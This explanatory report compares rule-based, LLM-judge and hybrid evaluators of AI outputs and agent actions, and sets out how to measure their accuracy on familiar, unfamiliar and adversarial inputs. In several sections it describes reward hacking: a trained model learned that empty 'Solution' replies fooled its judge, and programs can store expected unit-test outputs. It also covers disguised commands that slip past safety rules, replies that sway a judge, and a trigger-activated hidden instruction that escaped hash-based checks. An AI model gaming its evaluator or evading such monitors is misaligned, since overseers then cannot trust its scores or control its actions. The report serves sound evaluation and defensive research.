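# Rule-based, LLM-based and hybrid evaluators: accuracy on familiar, unfamiliar and adversarial inputs

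## What evaluators do, and what counts as a familiar or unfamiliar input

An evaluator is a procedure that passes or fails an AI system's output, such as an answer to a question, a piece of text, or a proposed action. Developers rely on evaluators because language models produce far more than people can check by hand. Some evaluators are tests that people wrote as code, some use a second language model to judge the output, and some combine the two. All of them make mistakes, and how many depends on whether the input resembles the ones their builders had in mind.

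Evaluators are most visibly used to score benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions on which developers compare models. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, included 1,324 hard mathematics problems, which a program graded. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that when the site replaced that program and regraded all 3,751 models, the average score on those problems rose by 4.66 percentage points, although the models had not changed.

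Evaluators also supply the reward in reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to training questions, an evaluator gives each reply a numerical score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Nobody reads the replies during training, so a model can raise its score by exploiting the evaluator's errors instead of doing the task better, which researchers call reward hacking. Scores aren't limited to 1 or 0. In one reproduction of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, described in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a reply receives 2 points for a full match with the reference answer, −1.5 for a partial mismatch, or −2 for an answer that is missing or that the program cannot parse, plus or minus 1 point for format.

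An evaluator can also check an AI agent's actions before they run. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a layer that intercepts each shell command, database query or package installation and returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn (run the action but alert the operator), review (pause for a person) or block. The evaluator has no reference answer to compare against, and one wrongly allowed command can delete a filesystem.

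### Rules and judges

A rule-based evaluator applies tests that people wrote as code. The simplest is an exact string match, which the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka recommends only where the answer has one canonical form, such as the label "positive" or "negative". For generated code he prefers unit tests, and for structured data he prefers a program that parses the reply and compares the required fields. The rules for checking mathematics can be more elaborate. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studied three commonly used checkers. One mainly matches strings. The other two interpret LaTeX, the typesetting language for formulas, so they can recognise many expressions that look different but have the same value.

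An LLM judge is a language model that reads the item, usually with written grading instructions, and returns a verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed the method for open-ended questions, where a rule-based program is extremely hard to write. Generative judges write out their reasoning before the verdict, while discriminative judges output the verdict directly.

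A judge's task depends heavily on whether it has a reference answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the difference using the set $\mathcal{A}_Q$ of correct answers to a question $Q$. Grading a reply $R$ means deciding whether $R \in \mathcal{A}_Q$, and the reference answer $a$ is one known member of the set. If it is the only member, string matching is enough. A mathematical answer may have infinitely many written forms, but symbolic rules often cover them, whereas an answer in prose has too many possible paraphrases to list. A judge with a reference has to decide only whether $R$ means the same as $a$ in the context of the question, while a judge without one has to decide whether $R$ is correct, which may amount to solving the problem.

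*Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (2026) tells its judge that it need only compare the final answer with the correct one, not solve the question. Chandak and colleagues measured how much having a reference answer helps. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of math problems, DeepSeek v3's agreement with the true labels was 0.98 with the reference and 0.72 without it, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. The true labels came from a rule-based checker, so the 0.98 shows only that a judge can reproduce a good rule on questions that suit rules. But the same team also collected human grades on two benchmarks that rules handle badly, and judges with a reference agreed with people almost as closely as two people agreed with each other. A reference is not always an advantage, though. If a question asks for any graph that contains a cycle, it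 is easier to check the reply for a cycle than to compare it with a reference graph.

Gated hybrids combine a rule-based evaluator with an LLM judge, and a stated condition determines when the judge runs or may change the rule's verdict. In a rescue gate, the judge reviews only what the rule rejected and may turn a rejection into a pass. In an escalate-only gate, the judge may make the rule's verdict stricter but never more lenient.

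### One question, four replies

Suppose four models are asked for the probability that a fair coin lands heads, and the reference answer is 0.5. They reply "0.5", "1/2", "50%" and "Let's solve this problem step by step." A person grading the replies would pass the first three and fail the fourth, which sounds like the start of a solution but contains no answer. These verdicts are the true labels against which the evaluators are compared.

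| Reply | True label | Exact string match | Symbolic equivalence checker | LLM judge with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "0.5" | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| "1/2" | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| "50%" | pass | fail | depends on the parser | probably pass |
| "Let's solve this problem step by step." | fail | fail | fail | should fail, but some judges pass it |

The string match compares characters, so it passes only the first reply. The symbolic checker converts the reply and the reference into mathematical objects and tests whether they are equal. This handles "1/2", but it handles "50%" only if the programmer accounted for percent signs. Hugging Face reports that the leaderboard's old parser could extract nothing from "100%". The new one reads it as 1, so it would read "50%" as one half. The old parser also required each reply to end with a set sentence around the answer, so a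 reply that gave the right number in different wording could fail before it was compared with the reference.

The LLM judge's verdict depends heavily on its instructions. The prompt in *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) gives 1/2 = 0.5 as an example of equivalence and counts a missing answer as wrong. *StudyBench* (2026), a physics and astronomy benchmark, has a checker that falls back on a judge instructed to tolerate unit conversions and equivalent algebraic forms, which would probably cover "50%".

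The fourth reply should be the easiest to judge. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of LLM judges on that exact sentence, using questions from many subjects and their reference answers. Qwen2.5-72B accepted it as correct 70.5% of the time, GPT-4o 23.8%, Claude 4 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 2.2%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures provide little evidence about any particular judge in use now. But they show that an LLM judge can routinely make an error that a string match would almost never make.

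### Counting the errors

Comparing verdicts with true labels gives four possible outcomes.

| | True label: pass | True label: fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator passes the item** | correct accept (CA) | false accept (FA) |
| **Evaluator fails the item** | false reject (FR) | correct reject (CR) |

All the usual measures are ratios of these counts:

- accuracy = (CA + CR) / (CA + FA + FR + CR), the share of all verdicts that are right
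- precision = CA / (CA + FA), the share of passed items that deserved to pass
- recall = CA / (CA + FR), the share of deserving items that passed
- false-accept rate = FA / (FA + CR), the share of bad items that passed
- false-reject rate = FR / (CA + FR), which is 1 − recall

On the four replies, the string match correctly accepts one, wrongly rejects two and correctly rejects one. Its accuracy is 50%, its precision 100% and its recall 33%. A judge that accepted all four would have higher accuracy (75%) and recall (100%), but its false-accept rate would be 100%. Four replies are far too few to measure anything, but the same thing can happen on a large test set in which most replies are correct, because accuracy then depends little on how the evaluator treats bad ones.

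Precision has a further weakness, which is that it changes with the mix of replies even when the evaluator does not. Let $c$ be the share of replies that are correct. The share that the evaluator passes is then

$$\text{pass share} = c\,(1-\text{FRR}) + (1-c)\,\text{FAR} = \text{FAR} + c\,(1-\text{FAR}-\text{FRR}),$$

where FAR and FRR are the false-accept and false-reject rates, and precision is $c\,(1-\text{FRR})$ divided by that share. Take an evaluator that wrongly accepts 5% of bad replies and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. If 80% of the replies are correct, it reports a score of 73%, and its precision is about 99%. On a harder benchmark where only 10% are correct, it reports 13.5%, and a third of the replies it passes are wrong.

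*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same linear relation to correct the reward in training. The relation assumes that the two error rates are the same for every item. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real errors depend on content, since certain phrases make a false accept more likely, and they treat the rates as averages.

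The term "false negative" has opposite meanings in the original papers of two related literatures, because its meaning depends on what the evaluator is looking for.

| Literature | What counts as "positive" | "False negative" | "False positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checking | a correct answer | a correct answer rejected (false reject) | a wrong answer accepted (false accept) |
| Safety | an unsafe output or dangerous action | a danger missed (false accept) | a harmless item flagged (false reject) |

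Huang et al. and Cai et al. follow the first convention, so a low "false-negative rate" in their papers means that the evaluator rejected few good answers. Yang and *Know Thy Judge* (2025), a study of safety judges, follow the second, so the same term means that the evaluator missed few dangerous outputs. To avoid this ambiguity, this report uses "false accept" and "false reject".

Cai and colleagues cite a finding that over 38% of the responses a rule-based checker had marked wrong were correct. That figure is a share of the rejected responses, whereas the false-reject rate is a share of the correct ones, so the two can differ widely. For Yang's four verdicts, a dangerous action counts as missed if it receives "allow" or "warn", and a harmless one counts as flagged if it receives anything except "allow", even though an action with a warning still runs.

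The labels treated as true can be wrong. Huang and colleagues took theirs from GPT-4o and then had two people check 1,000 examples; the agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.93. That is high, but an evaluator can still be marked wrong for a correct judgment when the label is wrong.

### Familiar, unfamiliar and hostile inputs

An error rate measures how often an evaluator is wrong on a particular kind of input. The terms "held-out", "out-of-distribution" and "adversarial" mean different things, but papers often use them interchangeably to describe their test inputs.

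A **held-out** item is one that nobody used to write, tune or train the evaluator, though it may still resemble the items that were used. Yang tuned rules and thresholds on 300 agent actions and kept another 630 for testing. The 630 cover the same categories of threat, so they are held-out but still in-distribution, meaning that they are new items of a familiar kind. The separation is imperfect because the rules had been patched before Yang scored them, so Yang does not call the test "zero-shot".

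An **out-of-distribution** item comes from a different kind of input. The label means little unless the difference is specified, which might be a new topic, a new model writing the replies, a new style or a new attack. Yang's third collection, 189 actions assembled independently of the rules, differs in how the actions are phrased and composed. A second annotator relabelled it without seeing the first labels.

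The same items can be unfamiliar to one evaluator and fairly familiar to another. Yang also wrote an extra set of cloud-security rules after studying development examples from the new collection, then tested those rules on the part held back. That test was out-of-distribution for the original rules but much closer to an ordinary held-out test for the extra ones. "Out-of-distribution" is even vaguer for LLM judges, since outsiders rarely know what text the model trained on. In practice, it can only mean that an input is unlike the examples used to tune the judge's prompt, threshold or final training.

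An **adversarial but fixed** input is one that somebody chose in order to make evaluators err and then left unchanged. In Zhao and colleagues' test, for example, every judge received the same ten replies with no content, including a colon, a blank space and the word "Solution". A fixed list makes judges easy to compare, but developers can train against it once it is public, and a perfect score shows only that a judge handles those ten replies correctly.

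An **adversarial and adaptive** input changes in response to the evaluator's verdicts. Zhao and colleagues found their list this way while training a model with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The model's replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words), and most were openers such as "Solution", which the judge kept rewarding. Nobody had told the model to attack the judge, but training reinforced whatever replies passed. "Solution" was an adaptive attack during that run and became a fixed one when the researchers wrote it down and tried it on other judges.

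Attackers can adapt to a judge without any training. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes attackers who generate many candidates and keep whichever one the judge scores as a success. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of bad items and its errors are independent, an attacker who submits 100 bad items has a 63% chance of at least one false accept.

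## Why rules and LLM judges err on different inputs

Rules tend to fail on inputs that their authors did not foresee. The argument for this has three premises:

1. A rule's verdict depends only on the features that its author wrote into the code.
2. Authors choose those features from cases they have seen or can imagine.
3. The true labels of unfamiliar inputs often depend on other features, or on the same features in a different form.

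If all three premises hold, a rule becomes less accurate as inputs move away from the ones its author had in mind. The first is true of any hand-written test. The second has exceptions, because some rules implement a definition instead of generalising from examples. For example, a program that searches a graph for a cycle works on graphs its author never imagined. Nobody has a comparable definition of a dangerous command, so people who write safety rules mostly work from lists of known dangers.

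Whether the third premise holds depends on the inputs. The first version of AgentTrust, which Yang described in May 2026, has a component that rewrites disguised shell commands into a standard form before the rules run. When Yang switched it off, the share of dangerous actions that the system missed rose from 6.4% to 15.7% on the collection of 630 actions, which includes about 95 disguised commands. Nothing changed on the collection of 300, which has few of them. The rules and the dangers were the same in both runs, but the rules missed some of the dangers when the commands were left in their disguised form.

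### Surface twins

In a June 2026 paper on the second version, Yang divides dangerous actions into two kinds. Lexical threats contain a fixed token, such as a setting that makes private storage public, that harmless actions almost never contain, so a rule can search for it. Semantic threats depend on intent, destination or content, and a harmless action can look the same. Surface twins are two actions that look alike to a rule but have opposite true labels.

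Suppose an agent runs the same command on two days to upload a file called "report" to a company's shared storage. On Monday the file contains sales totals that a manager asked for. On Tuesday it contains customers' home addresses, and the employee who requested the upload plans to take them to a competitor. A rule that looks for a pattern in the command will either block both uploads or allow both. A list of approved destinations will allow both, because the company's own storage is on the list. Yang concludes that no number of rules can separate such pairs.

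Yang wrote the extra cloud-security rules to test this. Overall accuracy on the held-out actions rose, but it did not change for databases, monitoring and software packages, three categories that Yang calls semantic.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Yang also labels network traffic and build pipelines semantic, yet the extra rules raised accuracy from 52% to 65% on network traffic and from 36% to 48% on build pipelines. Across the whole test, they cut the share of dangerous actions missed from 52.9% to 33.3%, while the share of harmless actions flagged stayed at 22.4%. That share should have risen if every newly caught dangerous action had a harmless counterpart in the test set that matched the same rules. Yang describes the extra rules as covering cloud services, build pipelines and Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, so they unsurprisingly did little for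 databases. The categories are also small, averaging about 24 actions each (189 actions in eight categories).

Another of Yang's experiments supports the claim better. Yang reused the verdict from the most similar past action, and on 98 semantic actions this was right about 58% of the time, close to the accuracy of always guessing the more common label. Similar actions often needed opposite verdicts. But this shows only that the similarity measures Yang tried could not separate them, and another rule might.

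### When no evaluator can tell the difference

Surface twins can be similar or they can be identical, and the argument is much stronger when they are identical. Suppose an evaluator receives only the text of the upload command, and let $a$ be the probability that it passes that text. The text is the same on both days, so $a$ is the same too. The false-accept rate on improper uploads is then $a$, and the false-reject rate on proper ones is $1-a$:

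$$\text{FAR} + \text{FRR} = a + (1-a) = 1.$$

This holds for a rule, an LLM judge or a person. Making the evaluator stricter only trades one kind of error for the other. The evaluator's score is also useless, because the bracket in the earlier formula for the pass share, $\text{FAR} + c\,(1-\text{FAR}-\text{FRR})$, is now zero and the score does not depend on $c$, the share of uploads that are proper.

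The best possible accuracy depends on how common each twin is. Write $x$ for everything the evaluator receives, and $\eta(x)$ for the share of items with that input that deserve to pass. No evaluator can have an expected accuracy above

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\max(\eta(x),\,1-\eta(x))\big].$$

If 95 of every 100 uploads that look identical to an evaluator are proper, its accuracy on them cannot exceed 95%, which it reaches by allowing all 100. Even a more capable evaluator cannot exceed this limit without more input, such as the file's contents, which might distinguish the improper uploads from the rest.

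Only one of Yang's five example pairs is identical character for character. In that pair, an engineer and an intruder run the same command to read a stored secret, the engineer to debug a failing service and the intruder to use the secret elsewhere. Yang says that no function of the command can separate the two cases, which must include an LLM judge that receives only the command. The other four pairs differ in their text, such as the destination, folder, query or package name, so some function of the text does separate them. An LLM judge that gets them right with its randomness switched off is one such function. For these four pairs, the claim that rules cannot do the job is therefore a claim about what rules people can feasibly write.

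The phone-agent benchmark in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) has a milder version of the same problem. The safe and unsafe choices can both be clicks on the same screen, so a rule can't distinguish them by the type of action alone, but it can if it also checks the target of the click.

Identical twins may also be rare in the test sets. Yang's labelling instructions require any two of the 300 actions with the same type and text to get the same label, so that collection contains no identical twins if the annotators followed the instructions.

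### Missing information and unwritable rules

When two inputs look alike but need different verdicts, an LLM judge can be more accurate than a rule only if it receives context that the rule doesn't, or if it uses knowledge that is hard to write as rules. These two cases call for different remedies.

Some errors in the first version of AgentTrust come from missing information. Yang explains that the system could not detect misspellings of popular package names because it had no database of package names. It also could not determine whether an upload was harmless when another program supplied the content, because the command did not show it. Yang assigns the upload case to the LLM judge, but a judge given the same command cannot see the content either. The sensible verdict is probably to ask a person, which a rule can return just as well.

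LLM judges also make errors when they lack information. When Yang added DeepSeek-V3 as a judge, it flagged routine work such as copying files to a test server. Yang attributes this to missing operational context, such as the project's policies or labels showing which machines are for testing.

A comparison between a rule and a judge is fair only if both receive the same information, which may not be true of Yang's. The judge's prompt has slots for a description of the action and for surrounding context, while the rules mainly match patterns in the command and its parameters. If the description gives the reason for an upload, the judge can consider that reason, but the rules do not use it. The reason may be unreliable if the agent wrote the description, because a hijacked agent could describe an improper upload as routine.

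Rules can also use context. *Sapien* (2026) contrasts a stateless policy, such as a fixed list of allowed actions, with a stateful one, which can depend on conditions that change while the agent runs. A stateful rule could allow uploads to shared storage unless the agent had opened the customer database earlier in the same task. This rule would distinguish Monday's upload from Tuesday's, though the commands are identical.

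Several designs use an LLM to decide which context matters. *Contextual Agent Security* (2025) presents Conseca, in which a model reads the user's task and some trusted context, such as the folder structure, and writes a policy for that task. Ordinary deterministic code then checks each action against the policy, but the policy itself can be wrong if the model misunderstands the task or what the user would want. *Sapien* takes a similar approach and gives the policy-writing model only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so that text planted in a web page or an email cannot influence the policy.

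*Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) has developers prepare policies in advance, with one for each purpose they expect a function to serve and a fallback for everything else. This brings back the second premise, because the policies cover only the purposes somebody predicted. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) argues that, without such context, a rule can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved address but cannot stop it from sending too much information to an approved one. It proposes turning norms about who may share what with whom into checks that ordinary code can run.

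Other errors remain even when the evaluator has all the information it needs, as when a rule has to recognise paraphrases of a reference answer. Similarly, in Yang's database pair, the text of the query shows that it will send data out of the database, but there are many ways to write such a query, and a rule that bans one misses the others. An LLM judge has an advantage here because its training gave it some grasp of what sentences and queries mean. More context would do little for the rule, but a more capable judge might do better. When the problem is missing information, more context would help, but a more capable judge probably wouldn't.

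### A stronger judge that accepted more

In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested a case in which the outputs often lack the relevant information. They treated a deployed AI system as six components: the model, its instructions, its tools, the source it retrieves documents from, its supporting software and the code that edits its output. They changed one component at a time and had evaluators score only the outputs. Nine runs with 120 synthetic tasks per condition produced 7,560 scored outputs.

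| Evaluator | Accepted from the unaltered system | Accepted from altered systems | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rules | 97.6% | 88.6% | 9.0 |
| Strict rules | 85.4% | 73.1% | 12.3 |
| Qwen3-8B judge | 99.9% | 89.3% | 10.6 |
| GPT-5-nano judge | 99.7% | 94.1% | 5.6 |

GPT-5-nano, the strongest judge in the test, accepted the most outputs from altered systems. Su and colleagues say this is because the alterations mostly left the answers correct. A better judge recognises correct answers more reliably, but a correct answer is no evidence that the system is unchanged. The strict rules accepted the fewest outputs from altered systems but also rejected about one in seven from the unaltered system.

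The explanation works well for changes to the supporting software, where GPT-5-nano accepted 99.7% of outputs, the same share as from the unaltered system. It works less well for changes to the code that edits the output, because those changes alter the text itself. GPT-5-nano accepted 77.4% of those outputs, while the standard rules accepted 61.9%, and none on tasks about protecting secrets. Some of the additional acceptances may be ordinary mistakes by GPT-5-nano. The results also don't establish that stronger judges generally accept more outputs, because GPT-5-nano is a small model run with minimal reasoning, and Qwen3-8B barely differed from the standard rules.

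These results also don't show that the judges graded the answers badly, since Su and colleagues had asked them about the quality of the answers. In a separate test, they asked GPT-5-nano to flag signs that an output came from an altered system. It flagged 54.0% of outputs from the unaltered system and 52.6% of those from systems with altered instructions. The false-reject rate is therefore 54.0% and the false-accept rate 47.4%, which add up to 101.4%. The two rates would add up to 100% for an evaluator that couldn't tell the two kinds of output apart, so GPT-5-nano did no better than chance even when asked directly about alteration.

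Su and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every evaluator that receives only outputs. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average difference between the two systems' outputs on the test inputs, measured as total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that the systems give to any event. For any test that examines $N$ independent outputs,

$$\big|\Pr(\text{alarm}\mid\text{altered}) - \Pr(\text{alarm}\mid\text{unaltered})\big| \le N\varepsilon.$$

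If $\varepsilon = 0.0005$, then 100 outputs can produce a difference of at most 5 percentage points. Given enough outputs, some test will succeed unless $\varepsilon = 0$, and the number required grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$.

An evaluator's ability to detect a problem depends on which inputs it tries. In one experiment, researchers added a hidden instruction to a system that took effect only when the user's message contained a trigger. On ordinary tasks, the altered system made the same decisions as the original. On 58 tasks that contained the trigger, 81% of its outputs were harmful. An evaluator could have noticed this if its tests happened to include the trigger.

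A simple rule caught all six alterations in the main study. It computed a hash of each component, a short code that changes when the contents change, and compared it with the hash on record. The rule did better than the judges because it had information they lacked. But it rejected a system whose instructions had only been reworded, and it passed one in which the researchers had hidden the trigger outside the list of components to check. That system produced harmful outputs on 86.2% of the triggered tasks.

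### Why judges make mistakes

Judges also make mistakes when they have all the information they need, partly for reasons similar to those that make rules fail. During training, a model learns which features tend to accompany good text, and it may rely on them even when they don't reflect a response's real quality. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a study of judges that grade recorded speech, describes this as shortcut learning, in which an easily observed property affects a judgment more than the quality being evaluated. For text, that property may be a response's length, its position in a list or the identity of the model that wrote it. For speech, it may also be loudness or pitch. A learned shortcut acts like an unwritten rule, so it can't be found by reading the code.

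In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts in LLM judges by changing only the date label on each response. Six models chose the better response in each of 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of creative writing. Each pair appeared once with the first response dated 2025 and the second 1950, and once with the dates swapped. Swapping the dates changed how often GPT-4o chose the first response by 30 percentage points on the factual pairs and 16 points on creative writing. For Claude 3 Haiku, the change on creative writing was 71 points.

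A date might be a reasonable basis for choosing between factual explanations, since old ones can be out of date, but it is harder to defend as a reason to prefer a story. Neither model ever mentioned the dates in its stated reasons, so reading them would not have revealed the effect. Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates in 57% of its explanations for factual pairs, but its choices still shifted by 32 points. These results may not apply to newer models or to evaluators that pass or fail a single response.

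Some LLM judge errors come from how criteria are interpreted or defined. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), a position paper that reviews earlier work, reports that judges often apply their own reading of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt, and mix up separate criteria such as fluency and relevance. The paper also compares three papers that used judges on the same summarisation benchmark but handled fluency differently: one gave the judge the benchmark's definition along with irrelevant material, one wrote its own definition, and one gave none.

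The same review lists several other causes. Judges tend to favour text from models in their own family. They may lack the expertise to grade tasks they cannot do themselves, although a reference answer reduces this problem. Small changes in prompt wording can alter a verdict, and so can superficial changes to the text under review, such as adding an apology to unsafe content.

That last weakness is serious because the system under evaluation usually wrote the text being judged. An LLM judge reads that text in the same prompt as its own instructions, so a reply can affect its score by addressing the judge directly, imitating a style that the judge tends to score highly, or just resembling the start of an answer, as in Zhao and colleagues' test with the word "Solution". A rule also processes text that the system wrote, but the text cannot change the standard that the rule applies. The main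 exception is a rule that runs the system's code, because the code may interfere with the test.

### Why consistency is not correctness

People can exploit a rule without influencing it, by finding inputs it does not cover. Yang acknowledges that commands with several layers of disguise can get past the first version of AgentTrust, because its rewriting step removes only the outer layer. Such a gap remains until somebody edits the rule. Rules that grade answers have gaps too. If unit tests check only ten inputs, a program can pass by storing the ten expected outputs. A model in training may learn to write such programs, which is a form of reward hacking.

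Rules are more consistent than LLM judges. Yang's rules always return the same report for the same input, but the LLM judge may not, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, because companies that host models do not guarantee identical results. An evaluator needs more than consistency, however. Chehbouni and colleagues borrow a distinction from the social sciences between reliability, which random errors reduce, and validity, which systematic errors reduce. A parser that cannot read "50%" is reliable, because it rejects that answer every time, but this systematic error makes it less valid.

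An LLM judge can also err in the same way on every run. Marioriyad and colleagues ran their judges at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed, and the labels still influenced their verdicts. Taking the majority verdict from several runs can reduce random errors, but it doesn't remove a preference that affects every run.

If a judge's verdicts vary, an attacker may get a bad item accepted by submitting it repeatedly. With a deterministic evaluator, the attacker has to find a different item, but one that passes will keep passing until somebody changes the evaluator.

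## How to measure an evaluator's accuracy in each regime

The first step in measuring accuracy on unfamiliar inputs is to identify how they differ from familiar ones and, where possible, to test one difference at a time. If a test changes both the topic and the model writing the answers, the team cannot tell which change caused the errors. A team that built its answer checker on algebra answers from one model could test it on algebra answers from a second model, then on geometry answers from the first. Each of these sets of answers is a regime, a kind of input for which the team reports separate error rates.

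### Holding out whole families

Many test sets come from a random split, in which developers set aside, say, a fifth of their items. Suppose 40 of the dangerous commands in a collection are small variations on one way of wiping a disk. A random split leaves about 32 of them for development and 8 for testing. A rule written from the 32 will probably catch the 8, but the score doesn't measure whether the rule catches ways of wiping a disk that are outside the collection.

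The remedy is to hold out whole families, such as every question on one topic, every answer from one model or every attack of one type. The number of families matters as well as the number of items, because five hundred examples of one new attack give a precise error rate for that attack but very little information about the next new one. With ten attack types, a team can hold out each in turn, retune the evaluator on the other nine, and see how widely the ten results vary. This works for automatically tuned evaluators but works badly for hand-written rules, because the people who write them cannot forget the attacks they have already seen. A better test for rules is a family collected after the rules are finished.

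The next step is to check for leakage, meaning any way that information about the test items reached the evaluator or its developers. Copies and near-copies are the easiest kind to find. Yang checked the 189 unfamiliar actions for leakage against the first version of AgentTrust. Public benchmarks may also be in an LLM judge's training data. Crayton (2026) avoided this in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* by writing 180 questions about invented cities, films and scientists.

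Leakage can also come from the way a team selects its items. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) made one hard test set by keeping items that at least one of their seven judges had got wrong, so the set depends on the judges it measures. On errors of omission in that set, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 70.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 59.2%. On a second hard set, built without using the judges' mistakes, Sonnet scored 36.7% and Haiku 33.3%. Haiku's lead did not reappear, though the second set had only 30 omission errors, too few to show that either model is better.

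### Labelling the items

People should label the items without seeing the evaluator's verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which audits whether recommended titles are in a catalogue, acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict and so biased the labels towards it. This makes the judge look more accurate than it is. Crayton recommends also hiding the study's hypothesis and the result the researchers expect.

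At least two people should label the same items independently, because their disagreements show how far to trust the labels. Raw agreement is a poor summary when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two people label 100 agent actions:

| | Second person: pass | Second person: fail |
|---|---|---|
| **First person: pass** | 70 | 10 |
| **First person: fail** | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 of the 100. But each of them passes 80% of the actions, so two people who labelled at random at those rates would both pass 64% and both fail 4%, and would agree 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they used. With $p_o$ for observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

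$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} \approx 0.38.$$

If the four cells had been 40, 10, 10 and 40, raw agreement would still be 80%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.60. The whole table is worth publishing because it shows the specific problem behind the low kappa here. At least one person failed 30 of the actions, but both failed only 10. For Yang's unfamiliar collection, kappa between the original labels and the second annotator's was 0.82.

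High agreement doesn't prove that labels are right. Crayton used two language models as raters, Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M3, and they agreed on 94 of 96 responses, a kappa of 0.96. Crayton treats neither as ground truth, since two models can share the same mistakes. People can share mistakes too, or work from vague instructions. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation, which found that researchers often gave labellers unclear definitions or none. They also cite a finding that a judge's correlation with human labels can look artificially high when the labellers were uncertain.

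A team should write a definition with examples before labelling begins, and keep disputed items in the data. Dropping them makes the test easier and removes the cases on which evaluators are most likely to differ. If 5% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect evaluator will score only 95%.

### Freezing the evaluator

Before scoring the test items, the team should freeze the rules, the judge's prompt, the model version, any threshold and the code that reads the judge's reply. Otherwise they can try many versions and report the one that happened to do best on those items.

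Rewording a judge's prompt can change its verdicts, even when the meaning stays the same. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave judges a record of an agent's actions and a written safety policy, and asked whether the agent had behaved safely. They then rewrote the policy without changing its meaning, for example by moving the exceptions into a section at the front. Three annotators confirmed that each rewrite was equivalent. To account for ordinary variation between runs, the researchers also ran the original prompt three times and subtracted the rate at which those verdicts disagreed. After this subtraction, the rewrites changed up to 9.1% of verdicts.

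The four judges in that comparison were small, cheap models. Weng and colleagues separately tested a frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found no excess changes, so stronger judges may be less sensitive to wording. But a developer who tries twenty prompts on the test set can still pick one that scored well by luck. Weng and colleagues propose publishing a "Judge Card" with the results, listing the model snapshot, number of reruns, parsing rule and audit date.

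Once developers have studied the errors on a test set and patched the evaluator, that set has become development data, and they need new items for an unbiased measurement. A system that keeps learning while it runs, as Yang's second version does, has no single accuracy, so a test can only measure the system as it was on a particular date.

### Why one overall accuracy misleads

Overall accuracy is a weighted average. If regime $r$ supplies a share $w_r$ of the inputs and the evaluator's accuracy there is $A_r$, then

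$$A = \sum_r w_r A_r.$$

In tests described in a later section, Yang's rules were 95.4% accurate on familiar actions and 48.1% on unfamiliar ones. If a tenth of the inputs are unfamiliar, their overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95.4% + 0.1 × 48.1% = 90.7%. If half are unfamiliar, it is 71.8%. Pooling Yang's 630 familiar and 189 unfamiliar test actions would give 84.5%, but that figure weights the two accuracies by how many actions of each kind Yang happened to collect.

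The mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs can also determine which evaluator is more accurate overall. An evaluator with 85% accuracy in both regimes is less accurate than Yang's rules when 10% of the inputs are unfamiliar, but more accurate when half are. The two are equally accurate when about 22% are unfamiliar. A developer who doesn't know the future mix can still publish the accuracy for each regime and let users calculate overall accuracy for their own mix.

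Each regime also needs both error rates, the share of harmless actions wrongly flagged and the share of dangerous actions missed, because one can change much more than the other and they have different consequences. Yang's rules wrongly flagged 2.1% of the harmless familiar actions but 22.4% of the harmless unfamiliar ones. Accuracy alone would not show which kind of error had increased.

Crayton gives an example with a hybrid evaluator. Six models answered the questions about things that do not exist, under six kinds of prompt, and the evaluator flagged responses that made unsupported claims. Rules settled the clear cases and an LLM judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, took the ambiguous ones. On 288 responses, the evaluator's F1 was 0.916. F1 combines precision and recall for the flagged class into one number:

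$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP} + \text{FP} + \text{FN}},$$

where TP is the number of unsupported claims that it flagged, FP the number of acceptable responses that it flagged, and FN the number of unsupported claims that it missed. Behind that good overall figure, the share of acceptable responses that the evaluator wrongly flagged ranged from 1 in 38 under one kind of prompt to 7 in 21 under another.

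The range may exaggerate the real differences. Each kind of prompt had only 48 responses, and a statistical test could not rule out that the underlying rates were equal (p = 0.105). A language model also produced the labels treated as correct. The example shows that an evaluator can have a high F1 even if its errors are very uneven, but it does not establish that this evaluator's errors were that uneven.

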